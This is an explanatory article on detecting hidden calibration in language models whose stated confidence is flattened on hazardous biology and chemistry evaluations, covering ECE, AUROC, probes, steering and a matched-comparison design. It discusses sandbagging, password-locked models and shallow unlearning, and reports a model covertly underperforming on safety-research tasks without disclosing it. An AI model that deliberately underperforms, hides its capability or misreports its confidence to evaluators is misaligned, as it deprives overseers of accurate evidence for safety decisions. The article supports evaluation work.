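# Measuring a model's hidden calibration when its stated confidence has been suppressed in dangerous-capability evaluations

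## Calibration, discrimination and dangerous-capability tests

A large language model's stated confidence is the degree of certainty it attaches to an answer, either as a number ("80% sure") or in words ("probably"). Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Most calibration research is meant to help ordinary users, who need to know when to trust a model and when to check it. The same knowledge would help someone who wanted assistance with a weapon, so calibration also matters to people who test models for dangerous abilities.

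Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions on hazardous biology and requests a confidence with each answer. The model says "about 50% sure" every time, and 60 of its answers are right. The stated confidence doesn't distinguish the 60 right answers from the 40 wrong ones, but it may still be possible to tell them apart by asking each question repeatedly or by examining the model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer). Anyone who can do so could pick out answers that are more reliable than average. Stated confidence is flattened when it is nearly the same for every question in a domain, whether the answer is right or wrong. An evaluator who takes flattened confidence at face value can underestimate how precisely the model could help a misuser.

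### What the evaluations are and what they decide

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI system has abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as through chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, lists three sets of commitments that depend on them: the companies' own frontier safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which underlies the Code, requires providers of the most advanced models to run evaluations to identify and mitigate systemic risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

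Under the company policies, a predefined safeguard takes effect if a model's measured capability crosses a threshold in some domain, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic ties classifier guards, access controls and security measures to one threshold that covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

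Evaluators often lack a clear pass or fail result. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming Astra model, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Such decisions depend on what evaluators can rule out, so an error that understates a model's usefulness to an attacker makes an unsafe decision more likely.

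The evidence comes in several formats. Multiple-choice tests run at scale with little human oversight. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) covers biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, and LAB-Bench, as Zhang notes, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on practical biology research. Open protocol questions have no answer options. OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols, to this format to make it harder and more realistic. In agentic tasks, the model uses tools over many steps. *ABC-Bench* (2026) is a set of such tasks for biosecurity. Major AI firms already use it before releasing models, and models match or exceed experts on some of its tasks.

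Uplift studies are trials that compare people who have a model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices they were assisting. The novices may have had trouble telling a model's good answers from its bad ones, but several other things could also explain that gap. By contrast, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized laboratory trial with 153 novices, found no significant difference in the completion of a core set of tasks.

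Calibration is easier to measure in some of these formats than in others. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, it requires a confidence and a verdict on whether the output is right for every item. In multiple-choice tests, the verdict is immediate. An open protocol question may have many acceptable answers, and a grader has to judge a page of text as simply right or wrong. For an agentic task, the evaluator must also decide what the confidence refers to. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) asked for the probability that a task was feasible, in a query separate from the task. They also found that an agent can recognize an obstacle and still fail to respond correctly. In one baseline, the agent identified the real obstacle in 84.4% of impossible tasks, but in only 40.6% did it also abandon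 the task for the correct reason and without inventing a result.

Developers rarely publish any of this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. McCaslin and colleagues' checklist includes uncertainty measures for a model's benchmark results but no item on the model's own confidence in its answers.

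### The measures

Let $N$ be the number of questions. For question $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p_i$, between 0 and 1, be the confidence that goes with it. Accuracy is the share of right answers, and confidence plays no part in it:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

A confidence signal is calibrated if, for every value $p$ it takes, a fraction $p$ of the answers with that value are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin $b$, which holds $n_b$ answers, with the accuracy there:

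$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual rate of success. A value of zero means perfect calibration. The value depends, sometimes heavily, on how the evaluator divides the predictions into bins.

The Brier score dispenses with bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence and the outcome, and lower is better:

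$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

*EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score decomposes into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Miscalibration adds to the score, while resolution, which is how far the success rate varies from one confidence level to another, subtracts from it. The uncertainty term, $A(1-A)$, depends only on the accuracy $A$.

Discrimination is the ability of a confidence signal to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, with confidences $p^+$ and $p^-$. Then

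$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^+ > p^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^+ = p^-)$$

so AUROC is the chance that the right answer carries the higher confidence. The second term gives ties half credit, a convention that *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out and that matters a good deal for flattened confidence. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

Two further measures describe what happens when someone sets the less certain answers aside. Choose a threshold and keep only the answers whose confidence reaches it. If $C$ of the kept answers are right and $E$ are wrong,

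$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{selective precision} = \frac{C}{C+E}$$

Coverage is the share of questions that still have an answer, and selective precision is the accuracy of those answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same counts but reports the complement of precision, the selective risk $E/(C+E)$, which is undefined when no answers remain. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) notes that, for a given set of answers, the precision at each level of coverage depends only on how the signal ranks them, so the numerical scale of the confidence does not affect it.

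### Why good calibration can be useless

Return to the model with 60 right answers out of 100, and vary only the confidence it states.

| Stated confidence | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every answer | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| 52% on right answers, 51% on wrong ones | 0.084 | 0.242 | 1 |

In the second row, the model gets 60 of 100 answers right and always states 60% confidence, so its calibration error is zero. But all 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so AUROC is exactly 0.5. The stated confidence is accurate on average but can't help choose among answers, because any threshold keeps all 100 or none. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a degenerate case of ECE.

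The third row shows the reverse. A one-point difference in confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so a person who noticed it could pick out the right answers without error. ECE and the Brier score barely reflect this, and an evaluator who rounded the replies to "about 50%" would lose the distinction. ECE is also very sensitive to bin width here. With bins narrow enough to separate 51% from 52%, it jumps from 0.084 to 0.492, even though the answers and confidences are the same.

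Something close to the second row happens in practice. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compared ways of getting better confidence from models on ordinary questions, including temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The constants were high, mostly between 5 and 10, and pulled confidence on all questions towards the average accuracy. ECE improved, but AUROC stayed poor. The study concerned ordinary miscalibration, not suppressed confidence, but it shows that a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a model's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

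### What latent calibration means

Latent calibration is the calibration and discrimination obtainable from a model's samples, activations or token probabilities (the probabilities it assigns to each possible next piece of text), whatever confidence it states. To measure it, an evaluator picks a signal and a method for converting that signal into a number between 0 and 1. The signal might be output consistency, which is how concentrated the model's answers are when it is asked the same question repeatedly. It might also be the activations, read with a correctness probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict whether an answer is right. The evaluator then computes ECE and AUROC on questions not used to fit the method.

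Any figure for latent calibration applies only to the signal and method used to obtain it, so a poor result with one pair does not show that another would fail. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that signals are not interchangeable, since the same model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Signals can also differ in scale for uninteresting reasons. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses only AUROC to compare stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers, because models often put their stated confidence on the wrong scale and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values.

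A probe's calibration depends on its design as well as on the activations it reads. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained correctness probes on an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts world events. The probe and the model's stated confidence both had an AUROC near 0.76, but ECE was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence. A different probe design reading the same model's activations ranked answers about as well but was persistently overconfident. This was ordinary misreported confidence rather than flattened confidence, because the model's stated confidence still ranked its answers.

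*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) measured calibration on hazardous subject matter, though again without any suppression. It tested a commercial model that writes no text and returns a probability for each answer option. On the 1,273 biology questions of WMDP, the model's accuracy was 85.2%, and the probability of its top option had an ECE of 0.036 and an AUROC of 0.855. The vendor also supplies a "confidence" field, which is a rescaling of that probability, so on a question with four options a top probability of 0.50 appears as 0.33. Across all ten datasets, reading this field as a probability of being right raised ECE from 0.034 to 0.091 and left AUROC almost unchanged. The pooled AUROC of 0.820 overstates how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within a dataset, because part of that separation can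 come from differences in difficulty between datasets. An evaluator making a claim about hazardous biology therefore needs the figure for hazardous biology alone.

The same audit helps separate three quantities that readers of an evaluation tend to confuse. The first is average accuracy, which depends only on the answers and was 85.2% on the biology questions. The second is the precision reachable by selection, which depends on how well some signal ranks the answers. When the auditors set aside the 40% of questions with the lowest top probability, accuracy on the rest was 97.1%. The third is stated confidence, which is what a model tells the person asking, and this model stated none in words. A model with the same answers and the same internal signal could say "50%" every time without changing its average accuracy or reachable precision, but someone reading only its statements could not identify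 the more accurate subset.

### Flattened confidence and sandbagging

Flattened confidence resembles sandbagging, a better-known problem that much of the relevant research addresses. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) use the term for a model that conceals its true capabilities, which could include deliberately reporting flat confidence. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) uses it more narrowly, for deliberately suppressing demonstrated capability on evaluations. The narrower sense is more useful here. It limits sandbagging to deliberate underperformance in the answers themselves, whereas flattened confidence affects the model's report about its answers and need not be deliberate, since ordinary training can also produce it.

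Sandbagging lowers a model's measured accuracy, because the model gets questions wrong that it could get right. Flattening a model's stated confidence leaves its accuracy unchanged but sharply lowers the AUROC of that confidence. Researchers study sandbagging with password-locked models, which they train to underperform unless the prompt contains a password that unlocks the hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues required each of their sandbagging models to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. A model that had only flattened its confidence would fail that requirement, because its answers are already as good as it can make them.

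Tests for one problem can therefore miss the other. On a forced-choice test, a score significantly below chance suggests that the respondent knows the right answers and avoids them, a principle that *Below-Chance Blindness* borrows from clinical neuropsychology. A model that answers honestly but states the same confidence for every answer would not produce such a score. Elicitation (prompting, training or any other intervention intended to bring out a model's full ability) can also miss flat confidence if the evaluator judges its success by accuracy, because a sandbagging model's answers can be restored without its confidence distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model could also avoid right answers and flatten its confidence at the same time. Its accuracy without the password would then understate what it knows, and its stated confidence would not help identify the answers it still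 got right.

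## How stated confidence becomes flat and what can remain underneath

Stated confidence on hazardous questions could become flat in several ways. A developer could train or instruct a model to hedge, or refusal training could change how the model reports certainty. An attempt to remove hazardous knowledge could flatten stated confidence but leave the knowledge in place. A model could also hold back without anyone intending it. Some of these would change only the stated confidence, while others could also damage the answers or the internal signal, leaving an evaluator less to recover.

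### Routes to flat confidence

An instruction alone can change a model's stated confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, added notes to a request for confidence on maths problems. One note told the model to assume it was probably wrong and to give less than 20 out of 100 for most problems. Another said that 40 to 70 was appropriate for most answers. Based on a pilot with one model, they expected stated confidence of roughly 10–20% with the pessimistic note and 45–60% with the moderate one.

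A model following the moderate note could lower its stated confidence overall and still give 70 to its right answers and 40 to its wrong ones. Example answers in a prompt can come closer to flattening stated confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 30 open models and found that the models' own scores tended to collapse into a narrow range when the examples in a prompt all carried the same confidence score.

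Training can also change the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, added a term to reinforcement learning that keeps the model confident when it is right and pushes the answer options towards equal probability when it is wrong. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model on commonsense questions, ECE was 0.160 with this term and 0.244 without it, and accuracy was about 74% either way. The term was meant to improve calibration, but a developer who applied the equal-probability target to every hazardous answer, right or wrong, would be training the model towards flat confidence, although the study did not test this.

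Yaldiz and colleagues also describe a possible motive for withholding confidence from users. Well-calibrated confidence could help attackers find the inputs on which a model is least certain, where jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards) are most likely to work. They suggest that developers keep calibrated uncertainty as an internal signal, for example to escalate risky requests, and not show it to users. They think this would reduce the danger but not remove it. They are discussing token probabilities in decision tasks such as content moderation, not a model's confidence in answers about weapons, and they name no developer that withholds or flattens confidence on purpose. Withholding confidence would also mislead an evaluator less than flattening it, because the evaluator would notice a missing number but could mistake a flattened one for a real measurement.

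Flat confidence could also be a side effect of training a model to refuse hazardous requests or to abstain when it is unsure. The model might learn to sound doubtful about a whole subject, even when it does answer. What remains underneath would depend on whether the training changed the model's internal confidence or only how the model uses that confidence to decide whether to answer.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers can separately influence a model's confidence and its decision rule for when to answer, at least on ordinary factual questions. The team gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its token-probability confidence from the first round predicted its abstentions far better than question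 difficulty did. The team then altered Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The team's analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26.2% to changes in the decision rule.

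The models were also told to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a given threshold. They abstained more often at higher thresholds, but their confidence from the first round still strongly predicted abstention, so the instruction seems to have mainly changed the rule for abstaining rather than the confidence itself. By analogy, if safety training only made a model more reluctant to commit to an answer, an evaluator could still find its internal confidence. The analogy is loose because the experiment involved neither hazardous questions nor refusal training. The signal was also a weak guide to accuracy. A probe reading Gemma's activations just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59.

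Unlearning is training intended to remove particular knowledge from a model. It is shallow if the knowledge remains and only its expression changes. A shallowly unlearned model might choose wrong answers to questions it could get right, which would lower its measured accuracy, as sandbagging does. Or it might still answer many questions correctly but express the same doubt about every answer. If both happened, a measurement of latent calibration would cover only the answers the model now gives, not those it could give once someone restored the knowledge.

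Finally, a model may hold back without being deliberately trained to. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, without disclosing that its work was worse. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Researchers deliberately train password-locked models to underperform, but nobody did so here. The finding concerns the quality of the work, not confidence, so it makes spontaneous flattening of stated confidence more plausible but is not an example of it.

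### Separate signals for accuracy and stated confidence

A useful signal can remain after a model's stated confidence becomes flat if the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar looked for this separation in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using questions from four datasets covering mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness. These models misreported their confidence even though nobody had trained them to suppress it.

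One prompt asked only for an answer. Another asked only how confident the model was that it could solve the problem. From activations under the answer-only prompt, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict how often the model got each question right across 50 attempts. A separate probe predicted stated confidence from activations under the confidence-only prompt. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations. If $w_a$ is the direction for accuracy and $w_c$ the direction for stated confidence, their cosine similarity is

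$$\cos(w_a, w_c) = \frac{w_a \cdot w_c}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions and the confidence probe up to 85%. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

Orthogonality matters because a push along one direction then leaves the reading along the other unchanged. Suppose that some form of suppression shifts the activations $h$ by an amount $\alpha$ along the confidence direction. The accuracy probe now reads

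$$w_a \cdot (h + \alpha w_c) = w_a \cdot h + \alpha\,(w_a \cdot w_c) \approx w_a \cdot h$$

Flattening that worked only through such shifts would therefore leave the accuracy estimate at that layer almost intact.

The low cosine similarity is weak evidence on its own. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, and orthogonal probes can still give correlated readings. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for each quantity and removed them from the activations. Without the ten directions for stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72–96% of its explanatory power, depending on the layer. This result is more informative for an evaluator because removing those directions resembles what thoroughly suppressing the reporting mechanism might do.

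They also tested whether the confidence direction affects the confidence a model states. They built a steering vector by subtracting the average activations for low stated confidence from those for high stated confidence. The middle columns below show mean stated confidence on the mathematics dataset when they added the vector at a strength of −0.75, 0 or +0.75.

| Model | −0.75 | 0 | +0.75 | ECE before adaptive steering | ECE after |
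|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% | 0.360 | 0.107 |

In adaptive steering, the accuracy probe estimates the chance of success on each question, and the researchers choose the steering strength that should make the model state that figure. Using the same procedure with a target of 50% for every question would presumably flatten stated confidence while leaving the estimate needed to undo it in the activations. Steering was less effective on the truthfulness questions, where the same range of strengths moved Qwen's stated confidence only from 52.6% to 64.1%. But vectors taken from the base models, which have had no instruction tuning, also moved confidence in the instruction-tuned versions, so ordinary post-training had not erased the direction.

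The separation depended on the prompt. When the researchers asked for both a confidence and a solution in one prompt, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy became opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.63 in one layer. Steering stated confidence in this setting also reduced accuracy. So if an evaluator asks for both in a single reply, flattening the stated confidence may also make the answers less accurate, and the evaluator could mistake this for a lack of ability.

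*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) also points to a partly separate reporting mechanism in a different pair of models. It studied ordinary overconfidence in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a factual question and then rated the answer in a separate step. The researchers intervened on ten internal components during the rating, so the answers stayed the same. On one dataset, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 in Llama.

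For Llama, a milder intervention gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). The answers were identical under both interventions, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score was the same. The stronger intervention therefore probably distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, despite its lower ECE. It was meant to correct overconfidence but may have partly flattened the model's confidence.

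Miao and Ungar asked for confidence before the model had written a solution, but many evaluations ask afterwards. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined ratings given after the answer, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions and again without any suppression. They concluded that the model forms a representation of confidence at the first token after the answer, before it processes any request for a rating, and retrieves that representation later when it has to state its confidence.

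In one experiment, researchers replaced the activation at the token just after the answer with the one from a different question on which the model had been less confident. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. In another, they stopped the position that produces the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer, which had little effect. Activations just after the answer explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six token-probability measures combined.

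The timing is useful to an evaluator because activations at one position in these models cannot depend on later text. An instruction to hedge that follows the answer therefore cannot change the activations already formed there, although a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation) or training could. An evaluator with access to activations can read them immediately after the answer and compare the result with the confidence the model then states. The stored representation is still only the model's own assessment, and it can be wrong. Gemma's stated confidence, which drew on it, had an AUROC of 0.71.

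### Ordinary bad reporting

Ordinary models often state confidence near the top of the scale, so a narrow range of stated confidence is not good evidence of suppression. On eight classification tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with the probability a model assigned to its chosen option. The question-level correlation between the two averaged only 0.135. Instruction-tuned models stated their confidence less accurately than base models, with an average expected calibration error of 0.287 against 0.191. Starting a prompt with criticism, approval or even irrelevant text raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the probabilities.

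Token probabilities can be flat as well. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled reasoned answers from three models, the final answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of them, whether the answer was right or wrong. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that supported a different answer, the model nearly always switched to that answer, again with a probability close to 1. The final token's probability thus reflected the conclusion of the reasoning and carried little information about whether it was correct. A reasoning model may therefore still contain a signal even if its stated confidence and final-token probability are both flat.

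Models' stated confidence is less well calibrated on difficult questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a hard benchmark with ten options per question. The models got 16–29% of the questions right, and their stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. On four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probabilities, or better. If hazardous questions are harder than the harmless ones they are compared with, a model's stated confidence may be less well calibrated on them for that reason alone.

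The measurement protocol can also change the result. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) used five open models and four datasets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured the answer's token probability.

| Signal, averaged over 20 model–dataset pairs | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
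| Token probability after a bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than token probability in one context and a lower AUROC in the other, even though the answers are identical. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. An evaluator who read the two signals under different prompts could therefore wrongly infer hidden calibration, or miss it where it exists. ECE hardly changed between the two contexts, even though the average token probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732, moving from underconfidence to overconfidence.

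Ordinary misreporting may be recognizable by its AUROC. In the first row of the table, the ECE of 0.433 is very poor, but the AUROC of 0.702 means that the models still tended to state more confidence when they were right. Flattening would bring AUROC close to 0.5. The level of stated confidence is a weaker clue. Ordinary models tend to be flat at around 90%, so a model that states 50% for every hazardous question and varies its confidence elsewhere would be unusual.

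Some apparent flattening will come from the evaluator's software. With one wording of the prompt, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a numerical confidence from fewer than 5% of Mistral-7B's replies on three of their five datasets. A script that filled the gaps with a default value would record the same confidence for nearly every question. Karmakar and Chatterjee's grading also failed when they asked for reasoning before the answer but scored only the first character of the reply. Measured accuracy on one benchmark fell by 72–88%, and any AUROC computed from those grades would have been meaningless.

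### A matched comparison

To distinguish flattening from these ordinary problems, an evaluator would compare hazardous questions with harmless ones that resemble them. For hazardous biology, the harmless set could be questions about routine laboratory biology in the same format. The model should be about equally accurate on both sets, because difficulty alone affects stated confidence.

The evaluator would then put both sets to the model under several prompts. Karmakar and Chatterjee offer a pattern with their five versions of each prompt. They paraphrased the instruction, reordered it, added three worked examples, changed the output format and made the task implicit. For each version, the evaluator would calculate the AUROC of stated confidence, $S$, and the AUROC of a latent signal, $L$, such as output consistency. The latent signal should come from the same prompt as the answers. The quantity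 of interest is how much larger the gap between them is on hazardous questions:

$$D = (L_{\text{hazardous}} - S_{\text{hazardous}}) - (L_{\text{harmless}} - S_{\text{harmless}})$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the latent signal has an AUROC of 0.75 on harmless questions and stated confidence has 0.70, a gap of 0.05. On hazardous questions the figures are 0.74 and 0.52, a gap of 0.22, so $D$ is 0.22 − 0.05 = 0.17. The latent signal separates correct from incorrect answers about equally well in both domains, but on hazardous questions stated confidence does so barely better than chance. If the model misreported its confidence in general, the gaps would be similar in both domains and $D$ would be near zero.

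| AUROC of stated confidence, harmless | AUROC of stated confidence, hazardous | AUROC of latent signal, hazardous | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Well above 0.5 | Flattening specific to the hazardous domain |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Well above 0.5 | Poor reporting in general |
| Well above 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | No usable signal, or one that this method cannot read |
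| Well above 0.5 | Well above 0.5, but with lower average confidence | Well above 0.5 | Hedging that lowers confidence without flattening it |

The comparison needs many questions. With 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.7 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.10. Since $D$ combines four such figures, a value of 0.17 from 100 questions per set could easily be noise. With 1,000 questions per set and the same accuracy, the margin on each AUROC falls to about ±0.03. The result should also hold across prompts. If $D$ is large under one wording and close to zero under the other four, the wording is the more likely cause.

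A consistently large $D$ would show that the model reports its confidence differently on hazardous subjects, but not why. An evaluator could test for a hidden instruction by removing the system prompt, and for a side effect of safety training by repeating the comparison on versions of the model from before and after that training, if the developer supplies them. A model that holds back on its own is harder to identify. OpenAI's approach with Astra is a useful precedent because it used matched tasks that differed in their stated purpose. An evaluator could likewise present the same questions as a safety test and as routine coursework, and see whether stated confidence becomes flat under only one description.

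## How flat stated confidence can hide usable precision

A matched comparison can show that a model's stated confidence is flat on hazardous questions while a latent signal still ranks its answers by how likely they are to be correct. How much this matters depends on what someone could do with the signal that they couldn't do with the stated confidence alone.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 hazardous questions, gets 60 right and states 50% confidence every time. Suppose also that a hidden signal, such as output consistency, splits the answers into two groups of 50.

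| Group | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High signal | 50 | 46 | 4 | 92% |
| Low signal | 50 | 14 | 36 | 28% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The signal ranks the right answer higher in 46 × 36 = 1,656 of the 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer and ties in 688. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (1,656 + 344) / 2,400, or about 0.83, against 0.5 for the stated confidence. The stated confidence wouldn't help someone choose the best 50 answers, so about 60% of the answers they kept would be right. If they used the signal, 46 of the 50 would be right.

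Flat confidence is just as unhelpful when it is high. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of an on-device language model, found that stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8%, barely varied, and had an AUROC of 0.471. This looks like ordinary overconfidence rather than suppression. The model's interface does not expose its internal probabilities, so the auditors could not check them for a better signal. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense similarly argue that a model that hedges on every response gives its users no useful signal.

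The gap grows when several answers have to be right together. Consider a five-step procedure that fails if any step is wrong, and assume that errors at different steps are independent. The chances of success at 60% and 92% accuracy per step are

$$0.60^5 \approx 0.08, \qquad 0.92^5 \approx 0.66$$

The second figure holds only if all five steps fall in the high-signal group. If each step is equally likely to fall in either group, that happens in one in 32 procedures. The average success rate across all procedures is still about 8%, because the signal doesn't change any answers.

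For most procedures, the signal is valuable because it shows which steps to check. A procedure with three high-signal steps and two low-signal steps succeeds about 6% of the time without checks ($0.92^3 \times 0.28^2$). If the user has time to check two steps and can correct any error found there, checking the two low-signal steps raises the success rate to about 78% ($0.92^3$). A user with only the flat confidence would have to choose two steps at random and would succeed about 24% of the time.

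These figures depend heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. A single misunderstanding of the method could cause errors in several steps at once. In the extreme case, where the steps are either all right or all wrong, the procedure would succeed 92% of the time if every step were in the high-signal group and 60% of the time at the model's average accuracy, a much smaller gap than the 66% and 8% expected if steps fail independently.

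### Precision at each level of coverage

A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate for every fraction of answers the evaluator could keep, not just half. The evaluator ranks the answers by the signal, then plots the error rate among the top-ranked answers against coverage, the fraction kept. The table gives points on the curve for the worked example, expressed as accuracy instead of error.

| Coverage | Flat stated confidence | Hidden signal | Perfect ranking |
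|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 60% | 71% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 92% | 100% |
| 25% | 60% | 92% | 100% |

The flat confidence gives a horizontal line. The hidden signal has only two levels, so it cannot rank answers within the high-signal group and stops helping below 50% coverage.

The best point on the curve depends on the cost of a mistake. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) makes the general point that a riskier task calls for more certainty before anyone trusts an answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* expresses this with a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1. Using a right answer earns $1-\tau$, using a wrong one loses $\tau$, and setting an answer aside earns nothing. Using an answer is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of being right exceeds $\tau$, and the average payoff per question is

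$$U = \text{coverage} \times (\text{selective precision} - \tau)$$

Suppose mistakes do a lot of harm and $\tau$ is 0.85. In the worked example, using all 100 answers gives 0.60 − 0.85 = −0.25, so a user who sees only the flat confidence would do better to ignore the model. Using only the high-signal half gives 0.5 × (0.92 − 0.85) = 0.035, a small gain but enough to make the model worth using. The signal loses its value when mistakes do little harm, and when $\tau$ is below 0.28, even the low-signal answers are worth trying.

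The same study measured how much a better signal helps when the answers stay the same. It compared two ways of deciding which trivia answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model, to release: the model's own calibrated estimate that an answer was true, and a selector trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. It worked less well on a second set of questions, where 43.0% of the answers it released were wrong and releasing none would have scored better. The study used ordinary factual questions and involved no suppression.

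### Selection on hazardous-knowledge questions

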